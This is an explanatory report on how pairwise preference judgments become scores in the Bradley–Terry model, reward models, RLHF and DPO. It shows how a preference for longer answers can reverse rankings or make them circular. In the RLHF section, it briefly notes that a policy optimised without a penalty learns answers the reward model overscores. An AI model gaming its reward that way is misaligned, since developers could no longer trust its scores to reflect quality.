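# Length preference and inconsistent rankings in learning from pairwise comparisons

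## How pairwise choices are turned into scores

Learning from pairwise comparisons uses statistical methods to estimate how good each of several items is from choices between two of them at a time. Psychologists have used such methods since the 1920s, and chess ratings use nearly the same arithmetic. In AI development, a person reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and picks one. A statistical model turns thousands of these picks into scores, which developers use either to rank chatbots or to train a chatbot to write answers that would score well.

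People who choose between two answers tend to favour the longer one. So do language models, the programs behind chatbots, when developers use them to make the choice. Longer answers are not always better, so the scores can place a worse answer above a better one. Sometimes the choices do not fit any single ranking. Both problems arise when the choices are turned into scores, a step simple enough to work through by hand.

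### Why developers ask for comparisons

Annotators could instead rate each item, say from one to five, but people use rating scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A 3 could therefore be a high score from one annotator and a low score from another. Annotators agreed modestly more when they chose between pairs. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings.

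Training the raters has limited benefit. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), even one person's scale can drift from day to day, whereas a comparison needs no scale and suits people without expertise. Some evidence suggests that experts also do better with comparisons. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged legal work that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order in about 67% of judgments, while scores against a detailed checklist did so in about 54%, barely better than chance. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

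Comparisons are also a cheaper source of training data than answers written by experts because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

A pairwise comparison doesn't measure answers against an absolute standard, so a wrong answer can win if the other is worse. Some developers record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, for instance on an eight-step scale, but in the cases Lambert describes they reduce this to a win or loss before training.

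A comparison also measures something different from a rating, rather than the same thing more precisely. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs, and the two methods gave different orders in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. Length is plausibly one of these qualities, since people can see at a glance which of two texts is longer.

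### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way from choices to scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. It gives each answer a single number, its score. If answer A has score sA and answer B has score sB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance climbs towards certainty as the gap widens:

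| Score difference | Chance that the higher-scored answer wins | Odds | The same gap in chess (Elo) points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 521 |

The difference between two scores equals the log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction because only the differences matter, so a score of 4 means nothing without other scores to compare it with.

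Nobody observes the scores, so they must be estimated from the choices. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded win. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole record, and a computer adjusts the scores to make that product as large as possible. In practice, programmers minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the same scores.

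Each recorded choice then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a larger push for a more surprising result. If the winner already led by 2, the model gave this result a probability of 88%, so the push is only 0.12. If the winner trailed by 2, the push is 0.88. The pushes balance when every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose annotators preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 73 of 100, and never compared A with C. The fitted scores for A, B and C are about 2, 1 and 0, so the model predicts that annotators would prefer A to C 88% of the time. Much of the model's appeal is that it can make predictions for pairs that were never compared.

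How far the scores can be trusted depends on whether people choose the way the formula assumes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if people do choose this way, and the data cover all the pairs, the best-fitting scores match the annotator's underlying preferences up to an added constant. When people choose some other way, the fit still produces scores that look no different.

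### Leaderboards, reward models and DPO

Leaderboards score whole chatbots rather than single answers. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known leaderboard, shows visitors answers from two chatbots and asks which is better, with a tie as one of the options. Each chatbot's score is a separate parameter fitted to the votes.

A plain Bradley–Terry fit is unsuitable for training, because a chatbot in training constantly writes answers that nobody has compared with anything, and the fit gives no useful score to such answers. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which their scores stay at zero. Developers therefore use a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. They typically take an existing language model and add a small layer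 that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score. Then they train it with the same Bradley–Terry formula, so that preferred answers score above rejected ones. Because the score is computed from the text, any feature of the text can influence it, and length is among the easiest for the model to learn.

The reward model is the middle part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early version appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compared short stretches of a program's behaviour and the program had to learn what they liked from as few questions as possible. For language models, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure in three phases:

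1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. They have it write pairs of answers, ask people to choose, and fit a reward model to the choices.
3. They let the model (in this role, the policy) write new answers and adjust it to earn a higher reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started.

The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on answers like those from the second phase. Its scores are unreliable for answers that are very different, and a policy trained to maximize those scores without a penalty will learn to produce answers that the model scores too highly. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

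Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model by a piece of algebra. For any reward r, one can write down the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. It takes the original model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

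r = β × log(trained model's probability ÷ original model's probability) + a constant

where the constant depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. What remains is a score that one can compute from the two language models alone, and developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly.

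To put numbers on it, let β be 0.1. Suppose training has made answer A a hundred times more probable than it was and answer B ten times less probable. Their scores are 0.46 and −0.23, a difference of 0.69, so the model predicts that people choose A about 67% of the time. (A factor of a hundred sounds enormous, but over an answer of 200 words it takes an increase of only about 2% per word.)

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) treats the plain model, scores computed from text, and DPO as cases of one framework, in which the loss on each comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. A limitation of the formula therefore tends to appear in all three.

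### What a single score rules out

The most important limitation of a model with one score per answer is that its predictions must be transitive. If A has a higher score than B, and B a higher score than C, then A has a higher score than C. So if the model predicts that people usually prefer A to B and B to C, it must also predict that they usually prefer A to C. Because the gaps between scores add up, it must also predict that A beats C by a wider margin than A beats B.

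Real choices may not fit a single ranking. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace violations to cases where different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide one and length another. Suppose that, in the earlier example, annotators also preferred C to A in 73 of 100 comparisons. Each answer would then have 100 wins in 200 comparisons. The fit would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, even though people had a clear preference in each.

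*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that single scores can reproduce a set of preferences only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their numbers. An equivalent test, used in the next section, is that the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. When a set of preferences doesn't meet this condition, the fit produces the closest set that does, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The scores then depend on which pairs people were shown as well as on which answers they preferred.

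### What a preference for length might mean

A length preference is a tendency to choose by length, whether or not the length adds anything. This tendency can appear in data for quite different reasons.

One possible explanation for length preference is that longer answers often contain more information, and someone who prefers them for that reason is making no mistake. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Participants who more often asked for shorter rather than longer answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. Requests in the same conversation, which came after the ratings, showed no detectable link. This pattern looks more like a lasting preference than a reaction to one particular answer, though it could also reflect a lasting habit of using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

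Readers who cannot easily check an answer may also take its length as a sign of care, and they will often be right. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback that teaching assistants and a language model gave students, and found a mild positive correlation between length and quality. But the teaching assistant who wrote the longest feedback scored below the language model, and one of the more succinct teaching assistants scored near the top.

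In the strict sense, length bias means that length changes the choice while quality stays the same, so testing for it requires holding quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for reward models with grade-school mathematics, where padding a correct solution leaves it correct. It sensibly allows length to affect a reward model's preferences, but wordiness alone should not make the model prefer a wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simpler measure for models that act as judges, which is accuracy when the better answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. A judge that scores 80% in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points.

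Outside such controlled tests, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer and that answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on the criteria that matter for safety. But the winners may have differed from the losers in other ways, so the study does not prove that length caused the worse safety results.

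This difficulty is called confounding. Two possible causes vary together, so their effects cannot be separated using the data. For example, suppose chatbot P is better and chatbot W is wordier. At equal length, voters would choose P 73% of the time, which corresponds to a quality lead of 1 point. But W always writes 300 words more, and voters in effect add half a point per hundred words. W therefore gains 1.5 points from length and ends up half a point ahead, so P wins only 38% of the votes. Voters who ignored length and thought W slightly better would produce the same 38%, and even a million more votes of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

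If P's answers vary in length and P wins 73% of the comparisons in which they are as long as W's, an analyst can add a term for length to the model and recover P's lead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that such adjustments can change rankings from crowdsourced votes considerably. But they don't show which explanation of the preference for length is right. If voters had good use for the extra 300 words, W deserved its higher rank and the adjusted ranking is wrong.

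The rest of this report refers to three kinds of failure. A cycle is a set of choices in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A reversal is a fitted ranking that puts the worse of two answers first, as happened to P, and it can occur even when the choices behind it are consistent. In the third kind, someone chooses A over B, and A's score goes down when the model takes that vote into account. Fageot and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when each answer's score is a separate parameter, but it can when the model computes scores from features of the answers, as reward models do.

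## When a preference for length makes rankings circular, and when it does not

Whether a preference for length can make choices circular depends on how the preference grows with the difference in length. If each extra word adds the same amount to an answer's appeal for everyone, choices cannot become circular, however strong the preference is. If people overlook small differences, or treat a very large difference much like a moderate one, circular choices become possible. These cases can be distinguished by computing a single sum.

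### The cycle-sum condition

Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds that people prefer A to B. This number is positive if most people prefer A and negative if most prefer B, and swapping the two answers flips its sign. For three answers, the cycle sum is

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A)

In the Bradley–Terry model, each term is a difference between two scores, so the sum around a loop of three is (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA), which is zero whatever the scores are. The scores cancel in the same way on longer loops.

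The converse is also true. If the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, one score per answer can reproduce all of them. Xing (2026) proves this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* by constructing the scores. One answer serves as the reference and has a score of zero. The score of any other answer is the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the reference. Every chain gives the same sum, because going out along one chain and back along another makes a loop, and the log-odds around a loop add up to zero.

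Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, compare the condition to currency trading. Exchange rates follow from a single list of prices only if nobody can make money by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. Log-odds correspond to the logarithms of exchange rates, and a nonzero cycle sum corresponds to a profit or loss on the round trip.

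This condition is demanding. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but ten scores contain only nine free numbers, because adding a constant to every score leaves the log-odds unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that for n answers, n − 1 numbers have to account for n(n − 1)/2 log-odds.

If people have compared every pair, it is enough to check loops of three. If some pairs are missing, longer loops need checking too. Jiang and colleagues draw a network of six items in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not. If the comparisons contain no loops, some set of scores fits the data perfectly, as in the earlier example without any comparisons of A with C. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests therefore cannot detect a bad fit in this situation.

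Majority preferences can have a nonzero cycle sum without forming a cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds around the loop are about 1, 1 and −1, so the cycle sum is about 1. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, because the first two imply log-odds of about 2 for A over C. But the order A, B, C agrees with every majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can rank responses in agreement with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle, which is a weaker requirement than a cycle sum of zero.

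Statisticians have terms for the steps in between. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines choices as weakly transitive if majorities for A over B and for B over C always come with a majority for A over C. Choices are moderately transitive if the majority for A over C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two, and strongly transitive if it is at least as large as the larger. The example with three majorities of 73% is strongly transitive, but the Bradley–Terry model still doesn't fit it.

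### A fixed amount per word

Now let the log-odds of choosing one answer over another be the difference in quality plus a term for length. Take three answers, of which the worse ones are longer. A has quality 2 and 100 words, B has quality 1 and 180 words, and C has quality 0 and 260 words. If each word adds k points, then

ℓ(A,B) = (quality of A − quality of B) + k × (length of A − length of B)

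Regrouping the terms by answer gives each answer a score equal to its quality plus k times its length. Since the log-odds are differences between these scores, every cycle sum is zero and no cycle can occur. The order of the scores, however, depends on k:

| Points per extra 100 words | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Share who choose A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
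| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 23% |

The worse of two answers wins when the length term exceeds the quality gap. Here, neighbouring answers differ by 1 point of quality and 80 words, so the ranking reverses once the preference for length exceeds 1.25 points per hundred words. The choices alone don't reveal the error, because they are transitive and the model fits them exactly. More data would only make the wrong scores more precise. Xing's examples of preferences that scores can represent but that still distort the ranking include a systematic taste for concise answers or familiar formats.

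The cycle sums are still zero when the bonus isn't linear in length. For example, an answer's score could rise with its length up to 500 words and then stay flat, or rise with the logarithm of its length. The sums are zero because each answer has the same bonus in every comparison. A preference that depends on the length gap between two answers can produce nonzero sums.

### When people overlook small gaps

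Suppose annotators ignore length differences under 100 words, and any larger difference gives the longer answer a bonus of 3. Of the same three answers, A and B differ by only 80 words, so only quality counts and A beats B by 1. B beats C by 1 for the same reason. But C is 160 words longer than A, so it gets the bonus of 3, which exceeds A's quality lead of 2, and C beats A by 1. The cycle sum is 3, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a 73% majority.

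These percentages are the same as in the earlier circular example, where a Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of all three comparisons gave a three-way tie. If annotators never compare A with C, the fitted model instead predicts that 88% would choose A over C, when 73% would choose C.

Outside these two situations, the ranking depends on how often annotators see the A–C pair, even though their preferences stay the same. If they see it half as often as each of the other pairs, A comes first, 0.47 ahead of C. If they see it twice as often, C comes first, 0.37 ahead of A.

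### When large gaps stop mattering

A preference for length can also level off. Suppose A, B and C have lengths 0, 1 and 2 (in hundreds of words beyond the shortest answer), and quality falls by 0.6 at each step from A to C. The length term is now tanh(length gap), which is almost proportional to the gap when the gap is small and flattens out towards 1 as the gap grows. One step in length adds 0.76 points, and two steps add only 0.96.

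B therefore beats A by 0.76 − 0.6 = 0.16, and C beats B by the same margin. But A beats C, because two steps in quality are worth 1.2 and two steps in length only 0.96. The majorities are narrow, at 54%, 54% and 56%. Length decides the close pairs here and quality decides the distant one, the reverse of what happened with the threshold, so the circle runs in the opposite direction.

Quality cancels out of the cycle sum, which has a size of 2 × 0.76 − 0.96 = 0.56 whatever the quality steps are. Whether a circle appears does depend on quality. With steps below 0.48, the longer answer wins every pair. With steps above 0.76, the better answer does. Only in between do the majorities form a circle, so someone who looked only for circular majorities would miss the same bias outside this range. (A saturating term of this sort is more than a textbook device: the length-controlled win rate, a correction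 for model judges, uses tanh for length too.)

### Tversky's theory of choice by attributes

The general theory behind these examples is more than half a century old. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes two ways to choose between options that have several attributes. A person can judge each option as a whole, adding its attributes into a total, and then pick the higher total. Or the person can go through the attributes one at a time, turn the difference on each into an advantage for one side, and add up the advantages. Tversky calls this attribute-by-attribute method the additive-difference model. A person who follows it prefers x to y when

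φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

Here u₁(x) is the value the person sees in x on attribute 1, and φ₁ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage. Each φ is continuous and increasing, and swapping the two options flips its sign.

Choosing by totals can never produce a cycle. For the additive-difference model, Tversky proved that the answer depends on the number of attributes:

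- With one attribute, choices are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(t × d) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, they are transitive only if every function is a straight line.

In the tanh example, the function for quality is a straight line and the function for length is a curve. No change of unit turns one into the other, so some answers must form a cycle, though not every three do. If quality levelled off in the same way as length, there would be no cycles, because tanh(quality gap) + tanh(length gap) is positive exactly when the sum of the two gaps is positive. The margins would still not add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires. With a third attribute, such as formatting, even matching curves would not prevent cycles. Real answers differ in many respects, so if people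 compare them attribute by attribute, their preferences would be transitive only if the function for every attribute were a straight line.

The threshold example resembles a rule that Tversky calls a lexicographic semiorder. An employer cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore chooses the more experienced candidate when two scores differ by three points or less, and the higher-scoring candidate when they differ by more. Suppose three candidates score 100, 103 and 106, and those with lower scores have more experience. The employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. This rule is the extreme case of the additive-difference model in which one φ is a step function.

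Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, call the employer's rule noncompensatory, because no amount of experience can make up for a clear gap in intelligence. The annotators in the threshold example weigh the length bonus against quality, so their rule is compensatory. Both rules can produce cycles, so a cycle doesn't show that anyone ignored quality.

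Tversky got some students to make circular choices between gambles, though later researchers have disputed how many really did. He doubted that such behaviour is irrational, since ignoring small differences saves effort and usually does little harm. But when choices are circular, the winner of a series of pairwise comparisons depends on the order of the pairs.

He also argued that people are more likely to form a total for each option when they see the options one at a time, and more likely to compare differences when they see them attribute by attribute. Annotators usually see two whole answers side by side, which doesn't quite match either case but is probably closer to the second for length.

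### Consistent people, circular majorities

Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majorities can run in a circle when each voter has a perfectly orderly ranking. Suppose answer A is correct but long and padded, B is short with a small mistake, and C is of middling length and packed with details, several of them wrong. Three annotators care about different things:

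| What the annotator cares about | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

The annotators who care about accuracy and detail prefer A to B, those who care about accuracy and brevity prefer B to C, and those who care about brevity and detail prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, and a Bradley–Terry fit again gives all three answers the same score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank, also cannot separate the options in such a cycle without a tie-breaking rule. Jiang and colleagues add that one person with several criteria can face the same dilemma. Somebody who always picked the answer that was better on two of the three criteria would have the same cyclic preferences.

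Counting the votes differently doesn't get rid of the problem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) gives a version of Arrow's theorem in terms of cycles. If a rule for combining individual rankings into a group preference accepts every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and settles each pair by looking only at how people rank those two options, then for some set of voters it produces a cycle through all the options. A Bradley–Terry fit never produces a cycle, so it must violate one of these conditions. It violates the last one, because its ranking of A and B can depend on how each of them did against C.

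Annotators who disagree only about how much length matters can also produce a cycle. *Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for assessing model judges, adds a term for the difference in length to the log-odds and gives each grader a separate coefficient. Each grader of this kind adds a fixed amount per word, so a cycle can arise only when several graders' choices are combined.

Suppose A, B and C have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each is a hundred words longer than the one before. Of the annotators, 70% ignore length and 30% add 3 points per hundred words:

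| Choice | Annotators who ignore length | Annotators who favour length | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 38% | 92% | 54% |
| C over B | 38% | 92% | 54% |
| C over A | 27% | 99% | 49% |

The group prefers B to A, C to B, and, narrowly, A to C. The annotators who favour length are already almost certain to pick the longer answer at a gap of a hundred words, so doubling the gap hardly changes their choices. The others become noticeably more likely to pick the better answer. The cycle depends on some randomness in the choices. If all the annotators always picked the answer that they themselves scored higher, the 70% would win every vote and there would be no cycle. Pooling annotators can therefore break the cycle-sum condition even when each person's length preference is harmless on its own, and most preference datasets pool many people.

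It is harder to say how common cycles should be. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of answers grows. They assume that each annotator builds a random ranking from the top down, with better answers more likely to come early. The result is probably less serious than it sounds, because in that model the chance that a random annotator ranks one answer above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The cycles therefore come from which annotators happen to be on the panel, not from the preferences of the wider population. A single cycle among thousands of answers may also be far from the top-ranked ones.

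### Splitting choices into a score part and a cyclic part

Cycle sums in real data are almost never exactly zero, if only because of chance, so a more useful question is how much of the pattern a set of scores can explain. Jiang and colleagues answer it with the Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry that splits the log-odds into two parts. The score part consists of the score differences that best fit the log-odds by least squares. The cyclic part is the remainder. It favours no answer overall, because each answer's gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others.

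For three answers that people compare equally often, the split is easy to calculate. Divide the cycle sum by three, and the result is the cyclic part of every pair. Subtract it from the log-odds, and what is left is the score part. The following table does this for the three length preferences, giving the values for A over B, B over C and C over A in that order:

| Length preference | Log-odds | Cyclic part of each pair | Score part | Order of fitted scores |
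|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points per 100 words | −0.6, −0.6, 1.2 | 0 | −0.6, −0.6, 1.2 | C, B, A |
| Threshold at 100 words | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Three-way tie |
| tanh | −0.16, −0.16, −0.24 | −0.19 | 0.02, 0.02, −0.05 | A, B, C (barely) |

The most damaging of the three preferences reverses the whole ranking but has no cyclic part. A large cyclic part is good evidence that single scores don't fit the choices, but a small one gives very little evidence about whether the ranking is right.

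Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the leftover part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. When some pairs are missing, they further divide this part into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. If nearly all the inconsistency lies within triangles, the broad order may be sound even though the order of close neighbours isn't. Their example is a panel of gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who almost all prefer the second group to the first. For a leaderboard, this would mean trusting the difference between 4th and 60th place more than that between 27th and 28th.

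Xing calculates that when choices are fairly even, the best possible scores lose information equal to about one eighth of the average squared size of the cyclic part per comparison. Xing also finds more cyclic structure in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain.

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't recover the score part exactly, because it maximises the likelihood of wins and losses, which is equivalent to least squares on the log-odds only when choices are close to even. Okahara and colleagues warn that even a complete and balanced set of win–loss comparisons doesn't guarantee that the fit recovers the score part cleanly. They also show that a property of a pair can contribute to both parts. The plain difference in length contributes only to the score part, while a difference that counts only above a threshold generally contributes to both.

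### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

In the examples so far, the majority preferred a worse answer in at least one pair. Xing shows that the ranking can go wrong even when the majority picks the better answer every time.

The theory starts from the fact that annotators have limited time and notice some differences more easily than others. For each pair, Xing writes

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

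The value of an answer is how good the annotator would find it after taking in everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier (zero or higher) that sets how much the difference in value affects the choice. The default covers anything that pushes the choice one way regardless of value, such as the position of the answers on the screen. The equation is motivated by economists' work on rational inattention, in which taking in information requires effort, but Xing uses it as a simplified description and does not derive it in full.

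If there are no defaults and every pair gets the same attention, attention only rescales the scores and the ranking stays correct. If attention varies from pair to pair, the cycle sums are generally not zero. In Xing's example, there are no defaults, and A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. For some small number ε, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. All three majorities favour the better answer, but the cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The fit subtracts a third of this sum from A's margin over B, which leaves ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3, so it ranks B above A. The scores are 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C.

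For example, when ε is 0.4, A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, while B beats C with 88%. The exact Bradley–Terry scores for A, B and C are about 0.98, 1.11 and 0. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A and C differ in value by twice as much as B and C do, but the comparison of A with C gets only a tenth of the attention.

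Length could plausibly cause this pattern, although it isn't part of Xing's example. If A is a long and careful answer whose merits take effort to check, people will pay little attention to any comparison that involves A. A could then lose first place even if nobody prefers short answers. The majorities contain no cycle, so a search for circular choices would find nothing wrong, but the cycle sum would show the misfit.

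A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, because choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. Xing's proof is very short. Take any values and any levels of attention whatsoever, and set the default for each pair to

default = log-odds − attention × difference in value

The equation then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a log-odds of 0.4. A might be better by 0.4, with an attention of 1. A might be better by 4, with annotators missing nine tenths of the difference. The two might be equally good, with a default of 0.4 in favour of A because it is longer. Or B might be better by 1, with a default of 1.4 in favour of A. Assuming no defaults rules out the last two explanations, but any set of values that agrees with the majority in each pair remains possible.

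Low attention also makes comparisons much less informative. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better. The bound grows with the inverse square of attention, so for small differences, a tenth of the attention means about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Separating the explanations requires another kind of information, and Xing suggests response times. In data from an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the size of the true difference was known. Some participants were six times as sensitive to it as others. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars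 were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times would be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because longer answers take longer to read.

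## How a vote for an answer can lower that answer's score

In a reward model, answers share features, so a vote on one pair also changes the scores of other answers and can even lower the winner's own score. This can happen even when the voter is consistent, and three answers are enough to show it.

### A vote that moves the winner down

Fageot and colleagues describe each answer by two numbers. Answer a is (1, 0), b is (2, 0) and c is (0, 1). The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Somebody prefers a to b, and nobody compares c with anything. The original example is purely numerical, but the first number could stand for length above average, in hundreds of words. Then a is 100 words longer than average, b is 200 words longer, and c is of average length but has some other quality.

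Both weights start at zero, so the model gives a a 50% chance of beating b, and the vote produces a push of 0.5. But a has no score of its own to push. All that separates a from b is that a is shorter, so one training step of size 1 moves the weight on length from 0 to −0.5:

| | a (preferred) | b (rejected) | c (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Score after the vote, computed from features | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
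| Score after the vote, if each answer has a separate score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The gap between a and b moved in the right direction, from 0 to 0.5, and the model now predicts a 62% chance that a beats b. But a's score fell, and c, which received no votes, now ranks above it. The order is the same if training continues to the end instead of stopping after one step, with a penalty of half the squared weights. The weight on length then settles at −0.40.

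Whether a's score falls depends on where the length scale starts, but the change in order does not, because only score differences matter in the Bradley–Terry model. If the model measured length from 300 words above average instead, a's score would rise from 0 to 1. But c's score would rise to 1.5, so c would still rank above a.

The winner's score falls because the features of a and b overlap. The overlap of two answers is the sum of the products of their matching features. In this first step, the winner's score changes by 0.5 × (the winner's overlap with itself − its overlap with the loser) = 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. When each answer has a separate score, the winner and loser share no features, so their overlap is zero and the winner's score always rises.

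The model's inference can be reasonable if a won because it was shorter. The voter may well like an answer of average length even more, and any model that scores new answers has to generalize in this way. But the inference is unjustified when a won for a reason that the model has no feature for, such as accuracy. The model then attributes the win to length, and a drops below c even though length had nothing to do with the vote.

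### Why an annotator might misreport

Suppose the voter wants a to rank above c. An honest vote for a over b puts a below c. If the voter falsely claims to prefer b, the weight on length rises to 0.5, and a scores 0.5 while c stays at 0, so a ranks above c.

Fageot and colleagues warn that people who notice such effects may stop using the system, ask to withdraw their votes, or vote tactically. This argument is theoretical. A tactical voter would have to know roughly how the model computes scores and care about the outcome. That seems more likely among people rating public content on a website than among paid annotators.

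### What it means for a model to be monotone

Bareilles and colleagues separate several properties that people might have in mind when they expect a vote for a over b to help a:

- **Pairwise monotonicity:** a's score minus b's score does not fall.
- **Individual-score monotonicity:** a's score does not fall, and b's does not rise.
- **Individual-probability monotonicity:** the language model becomes no less likely to write a, and no more likely to write b.

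The example with three answers satisfies only pairwise monotonicity. If a language model chose among them with probabilities proportional to e^score, its chance of writing answer a would fall from 33% to 31%, and its chance of writing answer c would rise to 51%.

The plain Bradley–Terry model, with a separate score for each answer, has all three properties. Bareilles and colleagues prove that a vote for *a* never reduces *a*'s lead over any other answer, which guarantees that *a*'s probability doesn't fall. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves pairwise monotonicity for a model that combines comparisons with ratings. In that model, a new comparison changes the gap between two scores unless its result equals its expected value under the model.

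For models that compute scores from text, Bareilles and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which they call local pairwise monotonicity. If one adds a vote for a over b with a very small weight, the gap between a and b does not shrink. Their theorem assumes that

- the scores and the loss change smoothly with the model's parameters;
- a vote for a always pulls the gap in a's favour, however large the gap already is;
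- training has reached a minimum of the loss, and moving the parameters slightly in any direction would increase the loss;
- some small change in the parameters would alter the gap.

DPO satisfies the conditions on the loss. A variant called IPO does not, because it pulls the gap towards a fixed target, so a vote for answer a can shrink a lead already larger than the target. Requiring the vote to have a tiny weight is reasonable when it joins many thousands of others. The assumption about the minimum is harder to accept for large neural networks, whose parameters can usually move in many directions without affecting the loss. For linear models with a suitable penalty on the weights, the guarantee holds for votes of any weight.

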